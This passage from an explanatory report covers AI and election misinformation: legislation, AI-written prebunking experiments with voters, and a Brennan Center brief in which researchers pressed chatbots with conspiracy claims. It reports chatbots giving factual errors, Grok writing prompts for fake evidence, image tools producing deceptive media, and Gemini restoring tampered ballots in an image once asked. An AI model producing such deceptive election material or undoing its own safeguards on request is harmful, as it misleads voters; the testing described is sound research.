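Lawmakers have concentrated on deliberate deception. OpenAI supports the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which would prohibit people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates. The Act doesn't seem to cover a chatbot's false answer about a registration deadline, because the answer isn't about a candidate and nobody is knowingly deceiving voters. OpenAI also supports a bill that would have the federal Election Assistance Commission write voluntary guidelines on AI for election offices. Bernard noted that neither bill appears to place any burden on the companies whose models produce deceptive media.

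California's AI Transparency Act requires AI companies to attach data about the origin of AI-generated images and to offer free detection tools. These requirements concern synthetic media, so they don't apply to a written answer about where to vote. In early 2024, many states were also trying to criminalize the spread of disinformation, according to the Los Angeles Times. Such laws could apply to a person who uses a chatbot to mislead voters, but they are poorly suited to a company's accidental error.

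Harris (2024) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI companies should be liable for their products. He also warned that lobbyists often get lawmakers to change every "shall" in a bill to "may" at the last minute, which makes its requirements voluntary. His warning is relevant to election rules because many existing commitments are already voluntary.

### Warning voters about rumors in advance

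Prebunking targets the voter instead of the chatbot. Before people see a false claim, they read a weakened version of it and an explanation of why it is false. An expert used to have to write these warnings for each new rumor. In two experiments around the 2024 election, Mitchell Linegar, Betsy Sinclair, Sander van der Linden and Michael Alvarez tested whether a language model could write them.

Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues tested AI-written prebunking articles on 4,293 registered voters. They released the study as a preprint, *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, in 2024 and published it in *Royal Society Open Science* in 2026. They assigned each voter one of five rumors, on subjects such as hacking, voting machines and voter fraud. Some voters read a prebunking article, while others read an unrelated article about remote work. Everyone then read a persuasive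 article promoting the rumor, which Savat reported was adapted from Breitbart.

Participants rated their belief in the rumor from 0 to 10. The average rose from 4.89 to 5.32 among those who hadn't read the warning and fell slightly, from 4.85 to 4.78, among those who had. The warning made a difference of 0.5 points, mostly by preventing an increase in belief. The effect was smaller but still statistically significant a week later.

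This experiment also compared AI-only articles with articles that people had reviewed, and found no distinguishable difference. Even for the AI-only articles, experts had already revised the model's instructions until its drafts needed no further edits, and the model also received facts about election security from CISA. The result suggests that people can do the careful work once, in the instructions, rather than for every rumor. But finding no difference doesn't prove that the two kinds of article are equally good.

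*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, manuscript dated July 14, 2026) reports the second experiment. A total of 5,432 registered voters took part between October 24 and November 4, 2024, and 4,385 of them answered a second survey on November 11–15, after the election. This time the rumors were about noncitizen voting and inaccurate voter rolls. The researchers assigned about nine in ten participants to a chatbot and the rest to an article, with the same core information in both. A comparison group got neutral material in the same formats.

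The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and followed a script. One part classified what the participant wrote, another tracked which question came next, and a third wrote the reply using the prebunking article and facts drawn mainly from CISA. This kept the conversation much closer to checked material than an ordinary chat with GPT-4o would be.

Belief in the assigned rumor was 0.32 points lower with prebunking than without it immediately afterwards, and 0.20 points lower in the second survey. The later estimate is fairly uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.05 to 0.35 points. The two experiments addressed different questions:

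| | Journal article and preprint | July 2026 manuscript |
|---|---|---|
| First-wave participants | 4,293 | 5,432 |
| Rumor topics | Five | Two |
| Formats | Articles | Chatbots (about 90%) and articles |
| Immediate change in belief | About −0.5 points | −0.32 points |
| Change at follow-up | Smaller but significant | −0.20 points |
| Immediate change in trust in the national count | +0.19 points | +0.16 points |
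| Trust at follow-up | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Main comparison of methods | AI-only and human-reviewed text | Chatbots and articles |

Articles reduced belief in rumors about as much as chatbots did, and a static article is much cheaper to provide. However, so few participants received articles that the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Chatbots had a larger estimated effect on trust in elections before the vote, but the gain didn't last with either format, probably in part because people's trust changed sharply once they knew who had won.

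Prebunking also reduced belief in the rumor topic that participants had not been assigned, by 0.48 points immediately and 0.44 at follow-up. Linegar and colleagues take this as a sign of broader resistance to election rumors. Oddly, the effect was larger than on the rumors the material addressed. Perhaps the persuasive articles partly undid the benefit for the assigned topic, or some participants guessed what the researchers wanted and became more skeptical in all their answers.

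These effects are modest. Before the experiment, Republicans rated their belief in the rumors at around 7 and Democrats at around 2.5, so a change of a third of a point closes little of that gap. But showing a short article to another reader costs almost nothing, and small effects can matter across millions of people. Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation* describes a public demonstration that drafts such articles from trusted facts.

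Prebunking can teach people why claims about dead voters are misleading, but it doesn't correct a wrong deadline for mail ballots. To address that problem separately, the team is working with state officials on chatbots that answer from each state's own laws and procedures. The chatbots' value will depend on whether they stay accurate as those laws change.

### The Brennan Center's recommendations

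In August 2026 the Brennan Center published *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?*, a brief by Norden and six coauthors. The researchers posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories and put false claims to six chatbots. Every chatbot disputed the claims, even under repeated pressure, but half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and one in three had a factual error. Claude correctly explained why bribing one election worker couldn't rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

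The products did much worse with fake evidence. Most chatbots declined to write 100 prompts for producing it, but Grok complied. Every image, audio or video tool in the test then made at least some deceptive material, and most chatbots couldn't recognize AI-generated images, including their own.

The brief's recommendations address technology companies, courts and lawmakers. Norden told Hendrix that companies should work with civil society groups and fact-checkers, and direct users to such sources for accurate election information. He also wanted chatbots to indicate their uncertainty more clearly. He called for a common standard or shared tools for images, because the California law lets each company embed data that its competitors' detectors can't read.

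In October, Ahmed gave companies more specific advice, which was to treat election content as a category that needs special caution, apply the same safeguards to fast and slow versions of a chatbot, and make refusals hard to undo. In a picture of someone tampering with ballots, Runway's image generator had replaced the ballots with ordinary mail, but Gemini put them back when the researchers asked.

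Much of this would do more against forged pictures than against wrong answers. For a voter asking about a deadline, the most useful recommendations are that chatbots refer users to a reliable source and admit when they are uncertain. Companies can make both changes without a new law.

The brief also advises voters to pause before believing or sharing a claim, to check it with an election office or an independent fact-checker, and to be wary of scandalous stories that appear just before election day. Hendrix wondered whether the people who most need this advice would read it. Ahmed acknowledged that voters will have to do most of the checking until companies fix their products. He wrote that the local or county election office is still the most reliable source for anything about casting a ballot.
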